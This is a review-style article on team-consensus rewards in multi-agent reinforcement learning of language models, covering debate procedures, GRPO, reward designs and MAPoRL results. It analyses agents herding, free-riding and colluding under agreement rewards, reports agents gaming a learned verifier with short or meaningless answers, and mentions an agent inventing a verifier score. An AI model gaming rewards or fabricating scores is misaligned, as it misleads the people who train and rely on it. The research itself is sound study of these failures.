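# Team-consensus rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models

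## How groups of language models discuss a question and how they are trained

A team-consensus reward is a training score that a language model receives for the answer it reaches with other models. The score may depend on whether the shared answer is correct or on agreement itself. These rewards are part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several learners that act in the same setting and affect one another's results. Here each learner, usually called an agent, is a language model, or one copy of a model, that takes its own turns in a group discussion.

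Training with team-consensus rewards combines two lines of research. In the first, researchers use only prompts to have trained models discuss a question. In the second, they train a single model using scores for its answers.

### A debate with three agents

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so copies of the same model often answer the same question differently. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation in a debate procedure. Several copies, called agents, first answer independently. A program then adds the other agents' full responses, including their reasoning, to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The exchange can last several rounds, but Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, counting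 the independent answers as the first round.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice puzzle about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the six numbers on the faces. In round one, the three agents answered 18, 1001 and 31. Each then read the other two responses, and in round two all three answered 31. This is correct because the eight products add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31. The final answer is decided by majority vote, which was unanimous after round two but would have been a three-way tie after round one.

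Agents do not always correct their answers so directly. In another of their examples, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One reached 225 by guessing, and the other correctly calculated 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent accepted the other's count of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. One round later it wrote that it agreed with the other agent on 595, without redoing the sum. The transcript does not show whether the other agent's reasoning or only its firmness persuaded the first agent.

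A more recent paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, puts the procedure in general form. The response of agent *i* in round *t* is a function of the question and of the responses that the agent can see from round *t* − 1, its own among them. A voting function then turns the last round's responses into one answer. Without any discussion, the vote simply runs on the independent answers. (Liu and colleagues number the independent answers as round zero, so their "one debate round" is the two-round procedure above.)

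Majority voting works well even without discussion, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right answers agree. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a reasoning model, reports that the model's single answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, were right 77.9% of the time, and that a majority vote over repeated answers raised this to 86.7%. The benefit shrinks when the voters make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the vote's error in which *N* agents whose answers have correlation ρ count as only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent voters, so five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. Discussion tends to raise the correlation, because the agents work from increasingly similar text.

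A debate is best compared with a vote among the same agents without the debate. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, Du and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a vote among three agents and 81.8% for three agents debating over two rounds. On grade-school word problems, the accuracies were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Each test had only a hundred problems, with a margin of about four points either way, so the gain over voting is convincing for arithmetic but doubtful for the word problems. Debate also took twice as many model responses as the vote. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards.

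The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice", the agents took longer to agree but gave better answers than they did with a shorter prompt. Du and colleagues found their agents generally rather "agreeable", and warned that a group sometimes settled on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it.

### Training one model by scoring its answers

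Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each next token, whereas a debate leaves them unchanged. In each round of training, the model answers a question several times, and a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method requires a scoring rule but no written example solutions.

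DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. The scoring rule compared the final answer with a known correct answer (the gold label), or ran the model's program against test cases, and added a score for following the required format. It did not score the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to the 77.9% mentioned above.

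Training methods share a common form of weight update, which *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare nine of them. For each token in a sampled answer, the optimizer moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, in proportion to the answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. If the advantage is negative, the weights move in the opposite direction and the token becomes less likely.

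Methods differ in where the expectation comes from. An older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict scores. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with that network. Their method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the average of its group:

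advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Take four answers, two right and two wrong, with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Other groups come out differently:

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
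|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is the only one in its group than when it is one of two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. When all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the question, so some training programs discard such groups and sample new ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny constant in the denominator, which keeps the division defined in this case.

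GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a model reaches the right result through a faulty step, training reinforces that step too. GRPO also limits how far the weights can move by capping the change in each token's probability and penalizing distance from a reference copy of the model.

Preference learning uses comparisons instead of scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a reference copy of the model. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training.

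### Training several agents at once

A model trained this way has only worked alone. Liu and colleagues see a mismatch, since in a debate the model must weigh other agents' reasoning, which it was never trained to do. The direct remedy is to train on the discussion itself. The agents talk, a scoring rule grades the group's final answer, and every agent receives that grade. Zhang (2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found that GRPO is the default in most of the multi-agent papers covered. In an industrial example from the survey, Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to train a model that assigns work to up to 100 sub-agents.

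GRPO has to be adapted for debates because it assumes that all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. In round two of a debate, an agent's prompt contains what the others wrote in round one, which differs from run to run. Four runs therefore give answers to four different prompts, and each score depends on both the quality of the answer and what the agent happened to read. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by branching at each turn. It samples four candidate responses from the same agent to the same prompt, compares only those four, and continues the discussion from the one with the highest score.

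More fundamentally, each agent's best behavior now depends on what the others do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock, but only until that player learns to play something else, even though the rules stay the same. In a debate, deferring to the other agents is a good habit if they solve problems carefully, but a bad one if they are deferring too.

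A shared score also gives little information about which agent earned it. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources on a grid and share every point. If one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the team scores and the first agent learns to walk away. The same problem occurs with language models. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the score of the group's final answer, so an agent with a wrong answer was rewarded whenever the group's answer was right.

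*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, supports three ways of assigning weights to agents. All agents can share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts and their place in the discussion. The optimizer then pools the experience of all the agents into a single update. Alternatively, subsets of agents can share weights, or each agent can have its own. Separate weights for each agent allow the most specialization but use the most memory and computation.

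Zeng and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost when agents in different roles share one set of weights. In one set-up, three "voters" solve a problem independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers. With a small model (1.7 billion parameters), the untrained group scored 31.2% on mathematics problems. After training, it scored 46.5% with one set of weights for everyone and 50.9% with one set for the voters and another for the aggregator. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but they also found a cause for the gap. The aggregator writes much shorter texts than the voters, and the standard way of averaging over tokens gave those short texts too much influence on each update, so the voters learned slowly. When the researchers corrected this imbalance, the shared model learned as fast and peaked as high as the separate ones, but its accuracy also declined after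 the peak, as theirs had.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses a different system, in which one agent searches and another writes the answer. It reports that shared weights did slightly better early in training, but separate weights overtook them later as the agents specialized. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the better choice depends on the task.

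All of these comparisons involve agents with different jobs. In a plain debate every agent has the same job, so there is less specialization to lose, and sharing weights is the natural choice and takes fewer computing resources. Even in the "separate" arrangement of Zeng and colleagues, the three voters share their weights. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote helps least when they do. Copies also learn the same things at once, so if training teaches one to rely on the others, it teaches all of them to do so, and there may be no agent left that solves the problem.

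GRPO computes advantages from any scores it is given, so it can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose two of four answers match, and the scoring rule gives 1 to each matching answer and 0 to the others without checking them against a gold label. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the model more likely to give the matching answer, whether or not it is correct. Even with a gold label, a score for the group's answer rewards each agent partly for what the others did. An agent can earn such a score by reasoning better, but there are often easier ways.

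## What a team reward can pay for

Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, A and B. Agent *i* answers *aᵢ*, the majority answer *m* is the one that at least two agents give, and the gold label is *y*. A scoring rule can compare these quantities in several ways, each of which gives a different reward.

Individual correctness compares an agent's own answer with the gold label:

reward of agent *i* = 1 if *aᵢ* = *y*, otherwise 0

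Group correctness compares the majority answer with the gold label, and every agent receives the result:

reward of every agent = 1 if *m* = *y*, otherwise 0

Agreement compares an agent's answer with the majority answer. This is a consensus reward, and it needs no gold label:

reward of agent *i* = 1 if *aᵢ* = *m*, otherwise 0

A weighted mixture puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on correctness and the rest on agreement:

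reward of agent *i* = *w* × group correctness + (1 − *w*) × agreement

If two agents answer A and a third correctly answers B, a reward for individual correctness goes only to the third agent, a reward for agreement goes only to the other two, and a reward for group correctness goes to none of them.

The term "team reward" describes who receives a score but not what the score measures. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a joint reward as any function that turns the situation and all the agents' responses into one number. In one of their experiments, two small models summarized the same Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The joint reward was a weighted sum of terms for the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap between their vocabularies, and their use of transition words. None of these terms compares a summary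 with the post, and the overlap term rewards each agent for resembling the other.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) shares rewards in the simplest way. It adds up everything that a lead agent and up to eight specialists earn in a run, then gives every token the same advantage without estimating each agent's contribution. Most of the score comes from the task, such as the proportion of software tests that a program passes, but the researchers also subtract points when the lead agent hires fewer specialists than its budget allows.

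Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) train language models without gold labels in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. One version of their method uses a majority-vote reward, which treats the most frequent answer in an earlier debate as correct and rewards any response that matches it.

### Four groups, one question

Suppose three agents answer questions with two possible answers, A and B, each correct equally often, and each agent alone is right with probability 0.6. If the agents answer independently, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The agents are unanimous in 28% of cases (all right or all wrong) and split two to one in the other 72%. On average, the fraction of agents who agree with the majority is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72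 × 2/3 = 0.76.

The same agents could instead all copy whoever speaks first, or always answer A without reading the question. They could also discuss the question and agree on one answer, which the example assumes is right 75% of the time.

| What the agents do | Individual correctness | Group correctness | Agreement | Mixture, *w* = 0.5 | Mixture, *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer independently and vote | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.76 | 0.704 | 0.659 |
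| Copy the first speaker | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Always answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Discuss and unite on one answer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |

Rewarding agreement gives all three unanimous groups a perfect score, though one of them is right three times in four and another is no more accurate than a coin toss. The independent voters score lowest, although they are right more often than the copiers and the group that always answers A.

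Rewarding individual correctness also fails to distinguish independent voters from copiers. Both score 0.60, because voting improves only the group's answer. A mixture of individual correctness and agreement would therefore favor copying whenever agreement has positive weight.

### How much weight correctness needs

If the reward gives weight *w* to group correctness and 1 − *w* to agreement, a group that switches from copying to independent voting gains 0.048*w* from better answers and loses 0.24(1 − *w*) from lower agreement. Independent voting therefore gets a higher reward than copying only when *w* is above 5/6, which means that correctness has more than five times the weight of agreement. It gets a higher reward than always answering A when *w* is above about 0.62.

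The threshold depends on the agents' accuracy. If each agent is right with probability *p*, above one half, the same calculation gives 1/(2*p*). Agents that are right 90% of the time need a weight of 0.56 on correctness, compared with 0.91 for agents that are right 55% of the time. So a fixed bonus for agreement is most harmful on hard questions, where agents answering independently agree least.

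Even a weight above 5/6 may not be enough to stop a group from copying. If one of the two followers begins to answer independently, the first speaker and the other follower still form a majority, so the group's accuracy does not change, but agreement falls from 1 to 0.84. Voting can help only when both followers answer independently on the same question. Agents that share model weights change together, but they still draw their answers at random, so at first this would rarely happen.

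Some rewards require agreement instead of adding a bonus for it. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes training that gives zero reward to negotiations that end without agreement. The agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. Better bargaining would produce these figures, but so would giving in sooner. In the three-agent example, if correct answers were rewarded only when they were unanimous, independent voters would score 0.216, far below the 0.5 for always answering A.

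A reward term's weight in the formula can also differ from its effect on training. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with yes-or-no problems, each shown to the model in several presentations. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 times the answer's agreement with the answers to the other presentations, measured relative to chance. Correctness had only 2/3 of the total weight, yet the agreement bonus had no effect. GRPO compared four answers to the same presentation, all scored against the same answers to the other presentations. Only two scores were therefore possible, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the bonus was too small to keep the correct answer from scoring higher. GRPO's normalization gives any two such scores the same advantages as 1 and 0.

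The researchers then put all sixteen answers to a problem into one group so that the bonus could change the advantages. The bonus changed the direction of the update by only about three degrees, because the majority answer was almost always correct. Under these conditions, an agreement bonus is harmless but useless. It has more influence when majorities are often wrong or no gold label exists.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) is a similar case. It trained three agents to judge whether tweets were sexist, each imitating a different cluster of human annotators. The reward combined whether an agent matched its own cluster with whether the three agents' majority matched the majority of all the annotators. The best version gave the team term a weight of 0.17. The training procedure kept samples with a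 total reward of at least 0.5 and discarded the rest. A sample that matched its cluster scored at least 0.83 and one that did not scored at most 0.17, so the team term could not change which samples passed. The agents got a team signal instead from earlier training examples labeled with the overall majority.

### Earning the reward without deliberating

Deliberation means discussion in which agents change their answers because of the reasons given, so that the group does better than its members' first answers. In the example, the group that discusses the question deliberates if it reaches 75% because of good reasons. Agents can earn a reward in at least three easier ways.

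Herding means adopting an answer because others hold it, without weighing the reasons for it. Agreement rewards encourage herding because the surest way to match a majority is to repeat its answer. Herding can also happen after the agents vote independently. If the odd one out of the three then switches to the majority's answer, agreement rises from 0.76 to 1, but the group's accuracy stays at 64.8%.

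Language models tend to adopt the majority answer even without team-reward training. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity. Across three models, 73–83% of these debates ended on the initial majority's answer, which was sometimes wrong. These percentages alone do not prove herding, because the majority is often right and careful agents would often join it too.

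Switching sides also hides useful information. When independent voters are unanimous, they are right 77% of the time (0.216/0.28), but when they split, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A reader who sees the split knows to be more careful, but once the dissenting voter has switched, every answer looks equally certain. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues more generally that showing a judge only what two debaters agree on can remove information about the correct answer but never add any. In the three-agent example, a judge who saw only the unanimous answers and had to guess the rest would be right 57.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the simple vote.

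Free-riding means leaving demanding work to others while sharing in the team reward. Rewarding group correctness encourages it because every agent receives the score regardless of its contribution. Even among the independent voters, an agent with a wrong answer is rewarded 36% of the time, because the other two are right, and an agent with a right answer goes unrewarded 16% of the time. Idleness becomes an advantage when effort has a downside, such as a penalty for long answers or a time limit. Even without one, training reinforces an idle agent's behavior each time its teammates succeed.

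Rewarding each agent for its own correctness removes this problem if the agents cannot read one another's answers. If they can, one may copy a careful agent's answer and get the full reward. Separate scoring also does not fix every weakness of joint training. When Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer, the voters still ended up less accurate than a model trained alone. The shared score widened this gap late in training but did not cause it.

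An agent that copies to avoid work is both herding and free-riding, but the two can occur separately. An agent that solves the problem and then drops its answer for the majority's is herding, even though it did its share of the work. An agent that sends empty messages while the others calculate is free-riding, even if it never adopts another agent's answer.

Tacit collusion means that agents settle, without explicit arrangement, on joint behavior that earns the reward but carries no information about the question. The simplest case is a group that always answers A. Its members do not need to see each other's answers, because a shared habit is enough, and copies of one model share many habits. The incentive to collude is strongest under an agreement reward, since any fixed answer earns the full score if every agent gives it.

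Correctness rewards give the same group only 0.5, but they protect less well when one option is right more often. If A were correct 70% of the time, always answering A would beat the independent vote even under a pure correctness reward. In Mohammadi and colleagues' English test set, always answering "not sexist" would have been right on 60.7% of the tweets. Before training, the three agents were unanimous on 96.8% of the tweets, and their majority was right on 72.5%. In the best trained system, they were unanimous on only 56.4%, but the majority was right on 90.3%. Mohammadi and colleagues treat agreement near 100% as a sign that the agents have come to behave as a single agent.

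### Which rewards researchers use

The survey by Zhang gives a rough picture of practice. Of its 84 entries, 51 have a reward type:

| Reward type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Combination of several rewards | 15 |
| One outcome shared by all agents | 10 |
| How well a lead agent divides and manages the work | 7 |
| Judgment of a verifier | 6 |
| Each agent's own outcome | 4 |
| Result of a debate | 4 |
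| Performance in a particular role | 3 |
| Quality of intermediate steps | 2 |

Zhang chose the entries by hand and warns against treating the counts as representative of the field. Combinations are the most common type, followed by shared outcomes. Agreement has no category of its own, and the nearest examples are a few methods that turn successful or majority-supported exchanges into training data.

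The survey's categories are also coarse. It lists *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) as a shared reward, but each agent's reward in that paper combines a verifier's score for its own answer with the later scores of all the agents. *Learning to Deliberate* (Yang and Thomason, 2025) uses what it calls a "consensus reward", but in this report's terms it is a correctness reward, because it is the correctness of the group's decision with an agent's input minus its correctness without that input.

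Some mixed rewards do include agreement as one term. In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add up an agent's score on the task, the quality of its contribution, and the similarity between its answer and a coordinating model's final answer. Their training adjusts only settings such as the randomness of the language models' answers, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025), agents receive no reward for consensus during training, but the final evaluation puts substantial weight on agreement. Agents that copy one another could also do well on that part of the evaluation.

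Researchers usually choose the weights in a mixture by hand, and Zhang found no method in the survey that balanced them automatically. Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 shows one way to limit the harm from a badly chosen bonus. The lead agent's reward combines success on the task with bonuses for working in parallel and for getting sub-agents to finish, and both bonuses shrink to zero during training. Otherwise the lead agent could collect them by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. An agreement bonus could shrink in the same way, and the weight on correctness would eventually exceed 5/6. But by then the agents might already have learned to copy, and no single agent could raise the group's score by stopping.

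## Training agents together on correct answers

MAPoRL (Park et al., 2025) rewards agents for correct answers rather than for agreement. Several agents debate a question, a separate model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning then updates all the agents together.

### How MAPoRL works

MAPoRL uses the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, with each round called a turn. Agents read the answers from all earlier turns before revising their own. In the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two agents and tested three, using three turns in both cases. All the agents were copies of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

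The scores come from a verifier, a language model with an extra output layer that estimates the probability that a solution leads to the correct answer. To train it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the researchers sampled solutions to 7,463 problems and kept 20 right and 20 wrong solutions for each. The verifier judged 91% of solutions correctly, while a single agent solved about 61% of the problems.

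The verifier also affects the debate itself. From the second turn on, each agent's prompt shows the score of every earlier answer, with a note that the scores are "generally quite reliable". An agent can therefore improve by following the scores, without weighing anyone's reasons.

The reward for an answer combines its own score with the scores of the answers that follow it:

reward = (own score + *γ* × average score of all agents in the next turn + *γ*² × average score in the turn after that + …) / (1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …)

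The sums run to the last turn, and the discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later turns. Park and colleagues call this reward "influence-aware" because an agent gets a higher reward if its answer helps the others do better later.

In one example, a serum makes a person grow an extra arm every three days and an extra leg every five, so 5 + 3 = 8 limbs grow in fifteen days. In the first turn, three agents answered 2, 12 and 4, and the verifier scored them 0.168, 0.122 and 0.090. In the second turn, all three answered 8, with an average score of 0.840. If the debate ended there and *γ* were 1, the first-turn answers would earn rewards of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. Each wrong answer would get about half of the maximum reward because the second-turn scores were high. Those scores add the same amount to all three rewards, so it is impossible to tell from a single debate whose answer helped.

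In the last turn, nothing follows, and the reward is simply the agent's own score, even if the agent copied its answer.

Park and colleagues also define simpler rewards that use only an agent's own scores, either from the current turn or averaged over the remaining turns. Their list of training settings includes the averaged version, with *γ* = 1, but not the influence-aware one. Some of their results may therefore come from training that did not reward agents for one another's answers.

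The optimizer is a multi-agent form of PPO. The base model stays fixed, and each agent has its own set of added weights for each turn, less than 0.2% of the base model's size. The network that predicts the reward is equally small. For simplicity, it takes as input only the question and the agent's current answer, so its predictions don't directly account for how helpful the other agents' answers were.

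Because the verifier is a trained model, answers can score well without being good. Early in training, the agents wrote very short answers with almost no reasoning. When Park and colleagues penalized short answers, the agents produced meaningless text on one of the tasks. Other answers repeated the same few tokens or added stray ones after the final result. The researchers added a penalty or a check for each of these failures, which made such answers much rarer.

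### Why both agents have to learn

Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that agents should learn together. In each turn, an agent either collaborates by contributing an unfinished idea or works independently with a familiar method. Collaborating earns a lower immediate reward (*R*col) than independent work (*R*ind) because an unfinished idea is less likely to be correct right away. But once the agents have collaborated enough, they can solve the problem, and each receives the full reward (*R*syn = 1) in later turns.

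The shortest version has two agents and two turns. (The definition counts each agent's collaborative acts separately, but the calculations require both agents to collaborate in the same turn.) Suppose that independent work earns 0.5 and collaboration 0.3. In the last turn there is nothing left to gain from collaborating, so only the first choice matters. An agent's total reward is then:

| First choice | Partner collaborates | Partner works independently |
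|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Work independently | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

If the partner collaborates with probability *π*, collaborating is the better choice when

(*R*syn − *R*ind) × *π* ≥ *R*ind − *R*col

With these numbers, collaborating earns at least as much as working independently only if *π*, the partner's probability of collaborating, is at least 0.4. Against a partner that collaborates only 30% of the time, collaborating earns 0.95 on average and independent work earns 1.0, so training teaches the agent not to collaborate. If the partner's weights are fixed, the partner will never become more cooperative in response.

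The outcome can change when both agents learn. Park and colleagues add a small bonus for keeping choices random and let it shrink to zero. In the limit, both agents collaborate if *R*syn is greater than 3*R*ind − 2*R*col, which is 0.9 in the example. (The paper swaps the two rewards when it states this result, but its proof gives this version.) In other words, collaboration must be worthwhile with a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. In simulated games of 10 and 20 turns, a learner usually avoided collaboration even with a fixed partner that collaborated 50–70% of the time. Two learners collaborated much more often.

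This is a good argument against training with an unresponsive partner, but it depends on collaboration leading to the right answer. Agents in the game can't copy each other or persuade each other of something false. The game also has a second stable outcome, in which both agents work independently, because an agent that starts collaborating alone sees its payoff drop from 1.0 to 0.8. Training together therefore makes collaboration possible but doesn't guarantee it.

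To make collaboration more attractive, Park and colleagues add four optional incentives to the reward. The *α* incentives concern an agent's revision of its own answer, and the *β* incentives concern its influence on others. Each one is a bonus for an improvement and an equal penalty for the reverse:

| Incentive | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *α*₁ | The agent goes from wrong to right when the majority was right | It goes from right to wrong when the majority was right |
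| *α*₀ | The agent goes from wrong to right when the majority was wrong | It goes from right to wrong when the majority was wrong |
| *β*₁ | The majority goes from wrong to right after the agent gave a right answer | The majority goes from right to wrong after the agent gave a right answer |
| *β*₀ | The majority goes from wrong to right after the agent gave a wrong answer | The majority goes from right to wrong after the agent gave a wrong answer |

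None of these is a consensus reward, because an agent gains nothing by joining a wrong majority. However, receiving a *β* incentive does not establish that an agent influenced the others. An agent can receive *β*₀ for a useless wrong answer if the others correct themselves for unrelated reasons. Setting the incentives to 1 or 2 changed how agents revised their answers but improved overall accuracy only modestly.

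### What training added to the debate

Park and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over between tasks. They used GSM8K and ANLI, a test in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of three agents after each turn:

| Test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
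| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The first turn is identical for the trained and untrained agents because the researchers trained only the later turns. On GSM8K, the trained agents finished 8 points ahead of the untrained ones. Nearly half of that gap came from the untrained agents losing accuracy by talking, and the rest came from the trained agents gaining accuracy. With 1,319 test problems, the difference is too large to be chance. The 3.9-point difference on ANLI is less certain.

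Park and colleagues found that training barely changed the models' accuracy when they were given a question with no discussion to read. The trained models solved 60.4% and 61.1% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 60.9% for the original model. On ANLI, they solved 45.8% and 45.3%, compared with 45.1%. The improvement with discussion must therefore come from better use of what the prompt contains, which includes the verifier's scores as well as the other agents' reasoning. A habit of trusting high scores would also carry over from one task to another.

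The serum example shows that the trained agents could do more than pick the highest-scoring answer, since all three first answers were wrong. Two of those answers contained the correct counts of five arms and three legs, which the trained agents added up in the second turn. The untrained agents made new errors instead, and one invented a verifier score of 0.932 for a wrong answer that the real verifier scored at 0.13. A test without visible scores would show how much of the average gain comes from the reasoning.

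Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates among untrained agents, then trained the model to reproduce 1,280 that ended in a correct vote with a high score. This supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, both about 11 points below the untrained agents. Many of the selected debates may have contained no correction to imitate, because the agents could have been right from the start. The researchers also say that far more examples might have helped.

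A fair test of debate against voting gives both the same number of responses. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, a software framework for training groups of agents, compared two agents debating for two rounds with a vote among four independent answers. These are the average accuracies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Untrained | After reinforcement learning |
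|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16.0% | 28.7% |
| Vote among four answers | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Debate with four responses | 19.5% | 32.1% |

Debate was slightly worse than voting before training and slightly better afterward. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which a single agent could also use. On the largest test, with 500 problems, debate after training scored three points higher than voting after training, a difference that could be due to chance.

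The details of the reward mattered more. Zhang and colleagues adapted an idea from MAPoRL and added a bonus when an agent did better than its own average in earlier rounds. With the bonus, debate training brought a different 3-billion-parameter model to an average of 45.6%. With only a correctness reward, the average was 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% that a single trained agent reached with one answer.

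### One model that learns to solve and revise

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the method that Liu and colleagues describe in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trains a single model for both parts of a debate. It rests on a calculation of when discussion helps. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the correct answer. The agent updates it by counting the other agents' answers and by adding the result of its own critique of their reasoning. If the others are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, counting their answers does not change *p* on average, and the expected new belief is

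*p* + *δ* / (*S* + *C*)

Here *S* is the total weight of the agent's earlier evidence, *C* is the weight of the new evidence, and *δ* measures how much more the critique favors the correct answer than the old belief did. If *δ* is zero, discussion changes answers without making individual agents more accurate on average. If *δ* is positive, accuracy rises, but by less each round, because *S* keeps growing.

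Training aims to increase *δ*. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program discards problems where all eight are right or all are wrong. The program then picks two solutions. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. The program presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt instructs the model to find where they conflict, check the disputed steps, and either defend its answer or switch. The model writes four or eight responses, depending on its size. Each answer from both stages earns +1 if it matches the gold label and −1 if it does not. There is no team reward or agreement term.

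Liu and colleagues compared this with the same training without the second stage. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics tests, with five agents and one round of revision:

| Model size | Training | One answer | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Solving only | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| 3 billion | Solving and revising | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
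| 4 billion | Solving only | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 billion | Solving and revising | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| 8 billion | Solving only | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| 8 billion | Solving and revising | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The single-answer figures come from a separate evaluation, so they are comparable only with one another. For the largest model, accuracy after debate rose by 8 points, with 2.5 coming from better first answers and 5.5 from a more useful debate. Unlike MAPoRL, this method also improved the model's answers when it worked alone. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% after debate when trained for 125 steps with self-debate and 52.9% when trained for 200 steps without it, so the additional training time does not explain the result. One weakness is that two AIME tests with only 30 problems each make up half of each average.

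The revisions themselves improved. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of agents that changed a wrong answer to a right one in the first round rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and the share that changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. These agents saw no verifier scores during the debate, so the result is better evidence than MAPoRL's that agents can learn to evaluate reasoning.

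On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, debate lowered this model's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9%. In one case that Liu and colleagues examined, the wrong solutions were much longer than the right ones, and more agents adopted the wrong answer each round. On the other three tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

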